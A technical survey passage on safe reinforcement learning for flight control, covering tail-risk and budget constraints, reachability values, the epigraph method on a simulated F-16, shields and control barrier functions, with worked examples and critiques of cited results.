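Suppose ten flights spend 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 seconds below the floor. The average is 2 seconds. At α = 0.8 the value-at-risk is also 2 seconds, because eight of the ten flights spend no longer than that. The CVaR is the average of the worst two flights, 8.5 seconds. The formula gives the same result. With ν = 2, the last two flights exceed ν by 2 and 11 seconds, which averages 1.3 seconds over all ten flights, and 2 + 1.3/0.2 = 8.5. If the last flight had spent 60 seconds below the floor instead of 13, the value-at-risk would not change, but the CVaR would rise to 32 seconds.

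CVaR can distinguish between the earlier section's three policies, which all average one second below the floor, but only if the designer computes it over a small enough fraction of flights, starting with the worst.

| Behaviour over 100 flights | Average | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flight dips below for 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| 10 flights spend 10 s below | 1 s | 10 s | 10 s |
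| One flight spends 100 s below | 1 s | 10 s | 100 s |

The second and third policies have the same CVaR for the worst tenth of flights. CVaR is an average over the tail, so within the tail it has the same weakness as the expected constraint. If the limit is 10 seconds for the worst 1 per cent of flights, one flight in 2,000 may spend 200 seconds below the floor, provided that the rest of that 1 per cent stay above it. The limit still guarantees that at most 1 per cent of flights spend more than 10 seconds below the floor, because value-at-risk is never greater than CVaR, so it is stricter than a chance constraint with the same figures.

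Chow and colleagues train for CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, adjusting ν along with the policy and adding a record of accumulated cost to the state. They prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies and test them on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements. A simpler version sorts the flights in a batch by cost and averages the worst ones. This estimate can be very noisy. For example, the worst 1 per cent of a batch of 200 flights is only two flights.

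### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do without a multiplier. The name is short for "safety augmented", and the method changes the simulator rather than the learning algorithm:

1. At the start of a flight, set the remaining budget z to d.
2. After each step, subtract the cost of that step from z.
3. Include z in the state that the policy observes.
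4. Pay the normal reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, replace the reward with a penalty at every remaining step.

(If the cost has its own discount factor, the second step also divides by that factor. The experiments set it to one.)

If an aircraft may spend one second below a floor, at ten steps a second, its remaining budget z starts at 10. After four steps below the floor, z is 6. The eleventh such step makes z negative and starts the penalty. Costs are never negative, so z cannot increase. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then use z to learn to fly differently when little of the budget is left.

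In theory, the penalty for going over budget is infinite, so any policy with a chance of going over budget has an infinite expected penalty. An optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within budget with probability one. The proof assumes that a policy with a finite expected penalty exists. If gusts follow a bell curve, there may be no such policy, and the theory then gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

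No algorithm can learn from infinite values, so in practice the penalty is a finite number n per step. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. They assume that costs and commands are bounded and that a small change in state or command only slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. They acknowledge that in some settings the policy for a large n may still not be close to one that satisfies the constraint with probability one.

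With a finite penalty, a policy can still gain by risking an overrun. If a route earns one extra unit of reward and has a one-in-1,000 chance of going over budget, the best policy takes it whenever the total penalty for an overrun is below 1,000. Discounting shrinks the penalty for an overrun late in the flight, just as it shrinks the cost of late violations in a CMDP. The trained network also only approximates the best policy, and the theorem does not limit how often its mistakes lead to an overrun.

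The experiments covered two pendulum tasks, a robot arm called Reacher, and robots navigating around a hazard in Safety Gym. Sootla and colleagues trained each method from five random seeds and tested each policy on 100 episodes. On the pendulum swing-up task, the augmented methods stayed within budget in every test episode, and Sootla and colleagues describe the policies as safe with probability one. A hundred episodes per policy are too few to establish that, since rare violations could easily go unseen.

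A separate comparison measured costs during training. The budget was 10 for Reacher and 20 for Point Goal, one of the navigation tasks.

| Method | Reacher: mean cost | Reacher: exceeded in 1% of episodes | Point Goal: mean cost | Point Goal: exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| TRPO with a CVaR constraint | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |
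| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Only the augmented version kept its 99th percentile cost within budget on both tasks, and it lost little reward. However, the Lagrangian methods did not converge on Reacher, which makes the augmented version look better by comparison. A 99th percentile within budget also doesn't rule out episodes that exceed it. On Car Goal, a similar task with a budget of about 20, Sauté TRPO had a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero. At most 1 per cent of episodes therefore incurred any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least about 22, so some went over budget.

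In the double pendulum task, cost builds up while the pendulum is in a forbidden range of angles. The budget was 40, and trained policies typically used about 38. An aircraft trained in the same way and allowed one second below its floor might well spend nearly a second there on every flight, if doing so earned more reward.

With z removed from the state on the same task, the policy could not observe how much of its budget it had used. It became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and performed worse. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but outliers became more common again at 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. This is an awkward limitation because, in theory, the penalty should be as large as possible.

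The penalty determines what kind of constraint the augmented state enforces. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) also tracks accumulated violation, but it limits how steeply the penalty can rise and lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. The method guarantees that the net violation over T steps grows no faster than roughly √T, so the average per step tends to zero, although the total may keep growing.

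### Simmer and violations during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations while the policy is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Simmer, which begins training with a strict budget and raises it to the intended one. The schedule is based on the observation that stricter budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. In the paper's Safety Gym tests, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. This schedule is the reverse of the one used in the flight-control study that relaxed its constraint early in training so that the policy could learn the task first.

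One version adjusts the budget with a proportional-integral controller, which compares the observed cost with a planned schedule. It raises the budget if costs are well below the schedule and lowers it if they are above. The other version learns by trial and error whether to raise, hold or lower the budget after each round of training. Both versions reduced the number of episodes that went over budget on the pendulum task. The controller did better, but it relied on a schedule that the designer had worked out beforehand.

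Both versions still had an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable for a method that starts with no model of the system. They offer no guarantee of safety, and the method needs more training data because it in effect learns a series of policies. Simmer has nothing to schedule if the limit is an altitude floor that allows no violations, because the budget is already zero and cannot start lower.

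### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the exact version of a budget for each flight. An *anytime constraint* with budget B requires

Pr( c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k ) = 1.

When costs are never negative, this is the same as requiring the final total to stay within B. The two requirements differ when costs can be negative, as when a vehicle refuels. A car cannot run on fuel it will buy later, so the fuel it has used, minus any fuel added, must stay within the capacity of its tank throughout the journey.

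Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The problem contains the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Suppose a drone may spend five seconds below its floor and can take any of three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Time below the floor | Reward | Reward per second |
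|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 60 | 60 |
| B | 2 s | 100 | 50 |
| C | 3 s | 120 | 40 |

The best choice is B and C, with a reward of 220. No Lagrange multiplier produces it, because any penalty per second low enough to make C worthwhile also makes A worthwhile, and all three together take six seconds. An expected constraint would allow A and B on every flight and C on two flights in three. The average reward would be 240 and the average time exactly five seconds, but two-thirds of flights would exceed the time limit.

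McMahan and Zhu show that with two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and they depend on costs that can add up to a very large number of different totals. The problem is much easier for a floor whose cost is 1 per violating step. With a budget of ten steps, there are only 11 permissible totals, so adding the total to the state makes the table 11 times larger. For a real aircraft, the number of aircraft states is a bigger obstacle than the number of totals.

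When the accumulated cost can take too many values, McMahan and Zhu round it down to a coarser scale. The resulting policy collects at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget B, but it may exceed B by up to a chosen amount ε or a chosen fraction of B. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in two seconds with a permitted overrun of 10 per cent.

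This may be acceptable for a budget measured in seconds. With an allowance of ten seconds and a permitted overrun of 10 per cent, no flight spends more than 11 seconds below the floor. A designer who needs a strict limit of ten seconds can plan with a budget of 10/1.1, or about 9.1 seconds. But a slightly smaller budget can greatly reduce the reward. In the shortcut example, reducing the budget from 5 seconds to 4.5 rules out taking B and C together, and the best remaining choice, A and C, gives a reward of 180 instead of 220.

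When the budget is zero, any cost is a violation. The relative version of the approximation allows an overrun of a fraction of the budget, which is also zero, so it leaves no room for rounding. The absolute version allows a cost of up to ε, and the designer cannot offset this by lowering a budget that is already zero. If the cost counts whole steps, an ε below one step permits no violation, but rounding on that scale saves no computation because the only permissible total is zero.

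The remaining budget doesn't help the policy in this case either, because it stays at zero until the first violation and so doesn't indicate that one is coming.

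## Constraining every state

Several methods provide a warning before the policy's first violation by training a second neural network to estimate how close the aircraft will come to the limit, or how far it will exceed it, under the best available control. If that estimate were exact, a policy could stay within the limit on every flight that starts from a recoverable state. The trained estimates are only approximate, and most of the policies that use them still violate the limit on some flights.

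### The state-wise problem

Let h(s) measure how far state s is beyond a limit, so that a positive value is a violation. For an altitude floor, h can be the floor minus the altitude, in metres. With several limits, h is the largest of the separate values, after scaling them to comparable units. The problem is then to

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) calls this a state-wise constrained Markov decision process. It imposes the same requirement as a CMDP with a budget of zero, but it leads to different training methods because it does not sum costs.

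No policy can meet this requirement from a state outside the recoverable set, so the problem has no solution if even a small share of training flights start there. A designer can restrict training to recoverable starts, or give the policy a different goal in unrecoverable states, such as keeping the violation small. Both options require knowing which states are recoverable.

### The reachability value

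Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, answers that question with a single number for each state. The *reachability value* V(s) is the worst future value of h under the best control:

V(s) = min over policies of [ max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ) ].

A state is recoverable exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. The aircraft in the earlier pull-up example has h = −40 when it is 40 m above its floor, but V = −9 because its best pull-up clears the floor by only 9 m. If it waits a second before pulling up, the worst value of h becomes +8, which is 8 m below the floor.

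The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst from the next state on. The controller can influence only the second, so

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows from command a. The same reasoning gives each command its own value, Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), V(s′) }, and a command is safe if Q(s, a) ≤ 0. If the aircraft starts in the recoverable set and always takes a command that meets this test, the next state is recoverable too, and so is every state after it.

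A discounted sum of costs, with a cost of 1 for each violating step, also identifies the recoverable states, since its lowest achievable value is zero there and positive elsewhere. But the sum is zero whether the aircraft clears its floor by 9 m or by 9 cm, and it is nearly zero when a violation is far off. A small error in a learned estimate can therefore hide the difference between a recoverable state and an unrecoverable one. The reachability value measures the remaining margin: it is −9 when the clearance is 9 m and −0.09 when it is 9 cm. It also measures the depth of the worst violation, but not how long the violation lasts.

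Engineers have usually computed V on a grid of states. According to So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is practical for up to about five continuous variables, and their F-16 model has 17. Learning V from simulated flights avoids the grid but raises another difficulty, because the recursion does not determine V by itself. A function equal to 1,000 m everywhere satisfies it as well, provided h never exceeds 1,000. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use a standard discounted version, which has only one solution:

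V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) }.

Discounting shifts the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Each update mixes in some of the present h, which is never greater than the worst future value, so the discounted V is never above the true V, and some unrecoverable states look recoverable.

Suppose an aircraft is flying level 40 m above its floor, and n steps ahead a downdraught will unavoidably carry it 8 m below the floor. The true value is +8. The discounted value is 48γⁿ − 40, which with γ = 0.99 becomes negative when n reaches 19, or 1.9 seconds at ten steps a second. With γ = 0.999, which Li and colleagues use for their aircraft, it becomes negative when n reaches 183. The discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, but at any γ below 1 the error is on the unsafe side.

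### A price for each state

One way to train a policy under a constraint at every state is to give each state its own Lagrange multiplier. A single multiplier gives the constraint the same weight in every state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones. Because there are infinitely many states, a neural network, λ(s), has to compute the multipliers.

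Feasible Actor Critic, one of the methods in the earlier fixed-wing comparison, works this way. It trains the policy to maximize

reward − E[ λ(s) (C(s) − d) ],

where C(s) is the expected discounted cost of flying on from state s, and it raises λ(s) where C(s) exceeds d. Flights from easy starts can no longer make up for flights from hard ones. But C(s) is still an average over any gusts that follow, and a positive d still permits violations from every state.

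Zhang and colleagues report that Feasible Actor Critic's results oscillate noticeably during training, which its authors acknowledge as a main limitation. The multiplier lags behind the policy, as a single multiplier does, and the multiplier network makes this worse. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state changes the network's weights, which also changes the multipliers at similar states that may be safe. Once the policy learns to avoid the danger, dangerous states become rare in the training data, and the network can lose the high multipliers it had learned for them.

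The 2026 method makes two changes. It adds the quadratic penalty that augmented Lagrangian methods use with a single multiplier, so the price that the policy faces at a state is

max{ 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) },

where F(s) measures future violation from s and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The method then fits the network to these new prices by ordinary supervised learning. Feasible Actor Critic instead takes a gradient step on the weights, which changes each price by an amount that depends partly on the shape of the network. Zhang and colleagues report steadier training than with earlier methods, along with better safety and higher returns.

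The paper also proves that the Lagrange multipliers converge to their optimal values and that any policy the training converges to is optimal for the constrained problem. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that F is convex in the policy. Convexity means that averaging the commands of two safe policies must give another safe policy. A drone flying towards a tower can avoid it by turning left or right, but averaging the two turns sends it straight into the tower. The paper describes convexity as necessary to guarantee the result, so the theorem does not cover many ordinary avoidance problems.

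The choice of F creates another difficulty. The paper's algorithm uses the discounted number of violating steps, which is never negative, so the multiplier at each state can never fall, just as a single multiplier cannot when the budget is zero. At an unrecoverable state, F is positive under every policy, so the multiplier rises indefinitely.

A reachability value can be negative, which lets a learned multiplier fall again, sometimes too far. Li and colleagues reran an earlier method that combines the two. In two of five training runs on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the multiplier dropped to about zero, and the robot then broke the limit at almost every step. They had tuned the method for one million training steps, while its published settings are meant for three million, so the failure may be less common with longer training.

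### The epigraph form

So and Fan do without a multiplier. They minimize a *task cost* J, such as the total distance from a target altitude over a flight, which has nothing to do with violations. An extra variable z serves as a cap on J. For a given z, the policy minimizes

max{ worst future h, J − z }.

If the result is zero or less, the policy keeps every limit and its task cost is within the cap. The best safe policy is the one that achieves this with the smallest cap z. The epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph, and the method searches for the lowest point in that region where the limits hold.

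Suppose a drone has three routes. The direct route has a task cost of 40 but goes 5 m below the floor. A detour has a task cost of 60 and clears the floor by 10 m, and a high detour has a task cost of 90 and clears it by 50 m.

| Cap z | Direct | Detour | High detour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 45 | Direct |
| 60 | 5 | 0 | 30 | Detour |
| 120 | 5 | −10 | −30 | High detour |

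With a cap of 45, the best value is positive, so no safe route has a task cost that low. The smallest workable cap is 60, and with it the drone takes the detour. A cap of 120 also works, but it allows so much extra task cost that the drone keeps more clearance than it needs.

The policy observes z as part of the state. Each step's task cost comes off z, much as Sauté RL subtracts violations from a remaining budget, and the value obeys nearly the same recursion as before:

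V(s, z) = max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′, z − l(s)) },

where l(s) is the task cost of one step. So and Fan train the policy over a range of z with a modified form of PPO. They then find the smallest workable z for a sample of states by repeatedly halving an interval, and train another network to predict it from the state. In flight, the first network chooses the command and the second supplies z. The method discounts only the task cost, so the limit itself does not suffer the shift in the boundary described above.

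A cap has a numerical advantage over a multiplier because it is only subtracted from the task cost, so it does not change the size of the gradient that adjusts the policy. A large multiplier magnifies that gradient, and dividing by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did, makes the task's part of it almost vanish. When some starts are unrecoverable, the multiplier keeps growing until it reaches a ceiling or training breaks down. A range for z is also easier to choose than one for λ, because z has the same units as the task cost. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since applied the form to road vehicles following a moving reference, and also report steadier training than with Lagrangian methods.

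### The F-16 in a low corridor

So and Fan's hardest test used a simulated F-16 with four controls. The aircraft had to descend to between 50 and 150 ft and stay there while flying north in a corridor 400 ft wide that extended from the ground up to 1,000 ft. The model contains lookup tables and abrupt changes, which rule out many methods that need smooth equations.

For comparison, So and Fan trained one version of PPO with fixed penalties on violations and another with a PID multiplier and a budget of zero. They also flew the epigraph policy with z held constant. In the table, a flight is safe if it never breaks a limit, and it holds altitude if it stays in the target band for the last 50 steps.

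| Method | Safe flights | Flights that held altitude |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty of 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty of 10 | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Epigraph, z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph, z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph, learned z | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The multiplier and the epigraph form with a learned z were about equally safe, but only the epigraph form performed the task it was trained for. So and Fan found that the three PID settings mainly changed how fast the multiplier rose before it destabilized training. With z fixed at 1.8, the aircraft behaved like the drone with too generous a cap, staying away from its limits and rarely holding the target altitude.

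The policy with a learned z still broke a limit on 17.7 per cent of flights. Nobody knows how many of those flights could have been safe, because the starting states came from a rough box that may extend beyond the recoverable set. In the table, 85.6 per cent of flights were safe with z at 1.8, so at least that share of starts must be recoverable. If both policies flew from the same starts, at least 3.3 per cent of all flights could have been safe but broke a limit with the learned z. According to So and Fan, this gap comes from small errors in the network that predicts z.

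### Diffusion policies with reachability

The tower example poses a problem for a trained network as well as for a convergence proof. The usual bell curve over commands cannot cover both turns without also covering the path between them. A diffusion policy can learn both turns and exclude that path.

Li and colleagues train such a policy with two learned values, one for reward and one for reachability. At each sampled state, training does the following:

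1. Take one command from the policy and seven random variations of it, and use the lowest Q among the eight as an estimate of V.
2. If the estimate is zero or less, steer the policy towards higher reward among the commands with Q ≤ 0, and away from commands that fail this test.
3. If the estimate is positive, ignore reward and steer the policy towards commands with a lower worst violation.

The last step lets the policy learn something useful from unrecoverable starting states, where a multiplier would only keep rising. After training, the policy produces one command at a time, and nothing checks that command against the reachability value.

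Li and colleagues' F-16 task closely follows So and Fan's. Safe Score Matching held the target altitude more often than the other methods compared, including the epigraph form. To measure safety, Li and colleagues counted how often the aircraft broke a limit after starting from a state that the method's own value network classed as safe. This excludes starts correctly classed as hopeless, but a method can improve its score by classing fewer states as safe. By this measure, Safe Score Matching had the lowest violation rate on the F-16 and on a three-dimensional quadrotor task. On a two-dimensional quadrotor task whose target path repeatedly approaches the limit, it classed the fewest states as safe, yet another reachability method had a lower violation rate.

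In the quadrotor study, the standard version broke a limit on 2.2 per cent of 500 test flights that started from states inside the limits. A version that used 32 candidate commands instead of eight had no violations, but it finished further from the target position and velocity. Zero violations in 500 flights is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 per cent. The improvement may also be partly due to chance, since this was one of nine combinations of candidate number and spread, and adding candidates did not reliably reduce violations at other spreads.

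On two tasks where simulated robots must stay below a speed limit for 1,000 steps, Safe Score Matching averaged 0.0 and 0.5 violating steps per episode. An augmented Lagrangian method averaged about 28 on both. Some of that difference arises because the Lagrangian method was trained to a budget of 25 violating steps per episode, while Safe Score Matching was trained to have none.

Li and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the effect of the diffusion policy from that of the reachability value. They trained an ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget of zero on a car-navigation task, using each kind of policy.

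| Method | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, bell-curve policy | 5.67 | 29.01 |
| Lagrangian, diffusion policy | 1.27 | 36.34 |
| Safe Score Matching | 1.00 | 36.10 |

Most of the improvement came with the diffusion policy. The reachability value reduced the cost only a little further, at least on this task.

### From the exact value to a learned one

In these papers, "hard" describes the problem the methods are meant to solve. If the reachability value is exact and the simulator is deterministic, a policy that takes only commands with Q ≤ 0 never leaves the recoverable set. Li and colleagues state that their trained policy does not have this guarantee.

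Li and colleagues do show that a bound on the error in the learned Q would be enough to identify safe states and commands correctly. If the learned Q is never wrong by more than ε, any command with a learned Q of −ε or less is safe. This margin also makes the test reject some safe commands. With ε at 10 m, it would reject the pull-up that clears the floor by 9 m. More seriously, the bound has to cover the error from discounting and hold for every state and command that the method checks, including rare ones. A small average error in training does not establish such a bound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when one holds, and their experiments use no margin.

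The violations that remained were as follows.

| Experiment | Starting states | Flights or episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| So and Fan, point mass on a line | All recoverable | 0% |
| So and Fan, hopping robot | Some perhaps unrecoverable | 16.7% |
| So and Fan, F-16 | Some perhaps unrecoverable | 17.7% |
| Li and colleagues, quadrotor, 8 candidates | Some perhaps unrecoverable | 2.2% |
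| Li and colleagues, quadrotor, 32 candidates | Some perhaps unrecoverable | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, car navigation | One fixed layout | 6.5% |

The point mass has only two state variables, and its recoverable set has a known formula. The PID multiplier also kept every flight safe there, so that result provides little evidence about the epigraph form in particular.

A random policy can also cause a limit to be met only on average. During training, So and Fan's policy chooses commands at random, and the recursion averages V over those choices. If half of the commands lead to a worst value of −20 m and the other half to +10 m, the average is −5 m and the state looks safe, even though half of the commands break the limit. To correct this, So and Fan remove the randomness after training and refit the value to the resulting policy.

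Nobody can remove gusts in the same way. A value network that averages over gusts can call a state safe even though some of those gusts would carry the aircraft through its floor. For a limit that holds whatever the air does, the recursion has to assume the worst gust w in the stated range:

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ max over w of V(s′) }.

Both studies assume that the state and command fully determine what happens next. Li and colleagues leave this worst-case version to later work, and So and Fan also do not account for errors in the aircraft model.

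Training can be unsafe even if the final policy is perfect. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for safety once training has converged from methods that keep every policy within the limits during training. All the methods above belong to the first group, and Safe Score Matching's violations on the speed-limit tasks peaked early in training. The survey lists no theoretical guarantee for methods in this group that rely on the policy alone. The guarantees it does list depend on further knowledge, such as the equations of motion, an accurate simulator, or a bound on how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to the next.

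## Filters that correct commands in flight

A run-time filter replaces any command that would take the aircraft out of the recoverable set. It works the same way whether the command comes from a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the policy, because the proof concerns only the filter. However, the filter needs a usable model of the aircraft, as the override in the Squires comparison did.

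### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest filter keeps a backup controller ready and accepts a command only if the backup would still work afterwards. At each time step it does the following:

1. Predict the state that the policy's command would produce by the next step.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. If the simulated flight keeps every limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can safely remain, send the policy's command.
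4. Otherwise, start the backup manoeuvre now.

Step 4 is safe because the previous check has already shown that the backup works from the present state.

The aircraft from the opening example is descending at 10 degrees and 100 m/s, and a 1.5 g pull-up uses 31 m of height. If the filter runs ten times a second and the policy keeps commanding the same descent, the aircraft loses 1.7 m per step. From 35 m above the floor, the filter accepts two commands, which take the aircraft to 33.3 m and then 31.5 m. The next command would take it to 29.8 m, where a pull-up would end about a metre too low. The filter rejects that command, pulls up from 31.5 m, and levels the aircraft off half a metre above the floor.

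The ending in step 3 matters as much as the manoeuvre. Level flight is a safe ending for an altitude floor over flat ground, but not with a mountain or a geofence ahead. Hobbs and colleagues suggest loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot hover. They call a collection of such safe endings a *backup set*.

This method needs only a short simulation at each step, not a map of the whole recoverable set. Like the pull-up formula, it leaves out states from which only a manoeuvre other than the backup would succeed. Extra backups reduce the number of such states but require more computation. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has one backup, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. With several backups, a filter can wait until only one still works and then fly it.

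The filter also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. An *unlatched* filter returns it as soon as the aircraft is back in a safe state. If the policy still commands a descent, control may pass between the policy and the filter many times. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. A *latched* filter holds the manoeuvre until a separate condition is met. The F-16's system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

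### Shields that remove actions

A *shield* does a similar job for a policy that picks from a finite list of commands. It removes the unsafe commands, and the policy chooses from the rest.

A shield that deletes only the commands that would break a limit at the next step can leave a drone with no safe command at the step after. Suppose a drone is 2 m above its floor, sinking at 3 m per step, and can slow its descent by 1 m per step each time. If it slows at once, it sinks 2 m and arrives exactly at the floor, which is allowed, so the shield permits the command. The drone is then sinking at 2 m per step, and even if it slows again, the next step takes it 1 m below the floor.

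To avoid such dead ends, a designer can divide the possible states into cells and prune them before flight. The first pass deletes every cell from which all commands break a limit. Each later pass deletes the cells from which every command either breaks a limit or leads to a deleted cell, until a pass finds nothing to delete. In the drone example, the first pass deletes "at the floor, sinking at 2 m per step", and the second deletes "2 m up, sinking at 3 m per step". The shield then allows only commands that lead to a remaining cell.

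Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, applied this method to a simulated air-breathing vehicle cruising at 35 km and 2,500 m/s. The policy chooses among 20 commands, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. Hard limits cover dynamic pressure, load factor, heating rate and Mach number. The state space of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass is divided into about 10,000 cells before pruning, few enough for the policy to be a table of the estimated future reward for each command in each cell. A softer envelope around the cruising condition affects only the reward, encouraging the vehicle to return if it strays outside.

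The paper shows one test flight, which started with the flight-path angle outside the soft envelope. The vehicle returned to the envelope and stayed there, and it never violated a hard limit. Rastgoftar did not fly an unshielded policy for comparison, so the test shows that the vehicle can recover with the shield active, but not how much the shield contributed.

The guarantee also applies to the table of cells rather than to the vehicle. The pruning tests each command from one representative state per cell, and the cells are large. If each of the four variables had ten values, and the table covered only the soft envelope's 16 km of altitude, every cell would be 1.6 km tall. A vehicle near the edge of a cell could easily end up somewhere the pruning did not predict. The training procedure includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit, a step that would be unnecessary if the guarantee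 covered the continuous simulation. In the model, the angle of attack changes instantly on command, and Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty to later work.

Some filters are neural networks, which removes the need for a table but also the guarantee. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one to correct the headings of simulated aircraft flying around thunderstorms. The network learned from a rule that classifies headings in 30-degree ranges as unsafe, desirable, or safe but undesirable. With eight aircraft, it reduced the rate at which they came too close to a storm from 5 to 1 per cent.

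The filter became less effective as Pang and colleagues added random errors to the aircraft's movement. At the highest level, the standard deviation of the error equalled the distance flown in a 12-second step, about 1.3 nautical miles. The rate of flying too close to storms rose from zero to 17.5 per cent, and losses of separation between aircraft rose from 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent. These rates may be acceptable for a planning aid backed by a separate collision-avoidance system, which is the role Pang and colleagues propose. Their training procedure also adds random noise to each command after filtering, so even a perfect filter would not have kept the executed commands safe.

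### Control barrier functions

A switching filter does nothing until almost the last moment and then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* allows a more gradual correction by limiting how quickly the aircraft may approach a limit. The function h(s) measures the remaining margin in state s. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the edge and negative beyond it, which is the opposite of the sign convention used for reachability above. At each step, the filter requires

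h(s′) ≥ (1 − λ) h(s),

where s′ is the next state and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. (This λ has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier.)

With λ = 0.1, an aircraft with a margin of 40 m may lose up to 4 m in the next step. With a margin of 10 m it may lose only 1 m, and at zero it may lose nothing. A margin that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative. With λ = 1, the aircraft could lose its whole margin in a single step.

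Usually many commands meet this condition, so the filter sends the one closest to the policy's own:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − λ) h(s) and u within the actuators' limits.

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter sends it unchanged. Suppose a quadcopter can set its vertical speed almost instantly, is 10 m above its floor, and has a filter that runs ten times a second with λ = 0.02. The filter lets it lose at most 0.2 m of height in the next step, which limits its descent to 2 m/s. A commanded descent of 5 m/s is therefore reduced to 2 m/s, while a command of 1 m/s is left unchanged.

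The quadcopter can use its height above the floor as h because it can stop descending immediately. This fails for a fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft from the earlier example, descending at 10 degrees and 100 m/s, loses 1.7 m per step. With λ = 0.1, the condition allows this until the aircraft is about 17 m above the floor. The filter then requires a much slower descent at the next step, which no command can produce. A 1.5 g pull-up from that height ends about 14 m below the floor. The optimization has no solution because the aircraft left the recoverable set when it descended through 31 m, and h does not show when this happens.

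A better choice subtracts the height that the pull-up needs:

h(s) = height above the floor − V²(1 − cos θ)/(g(n − 1)).

During the pull-up, the aircraft's height and the height it still needs fall by the same amount, so h stays constant. The pull-up therefore always meets the condition, and the optimization always has a solution. The filter now starts to make the descent shallower at about 48 m, where h is 17 m, whereas the switching filter did not intervene until 31.5 m. Correcting gradually reduces the usable airspace near the floor, although a larger λ restores part of it.

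All this assumes that the aircraft can deliver 1.5 g. A wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of its speed, so an aircraft that can just reach 1.5 g at 100 m/s can reach only about 1.2 g at 90 m/s. At 90 m/s, it needs 58 m of height to level off from a 10-degree descent, while the formula with n fixed at 1.5 gives 25 m. At 80 m/s, its wing cannot support its weight in level flight.

When an actuator saturates in this way, the optimization may again have no solution. The software then has to relax the limit or send the best command it can, and either way the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation of h must therefore account for the control limits, because clamping the command afterwards does not make an unrecoverable state recoverable.

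### Guardrails on a modified F-16

Finding a suitable h for a whole aircraft is difficult, particularly when its controls have limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid needing a formula by simulating a backup manoeuvre during flight and using the smallest margin along it as h. They tested their filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomy software in flight. To their knowledge, it was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

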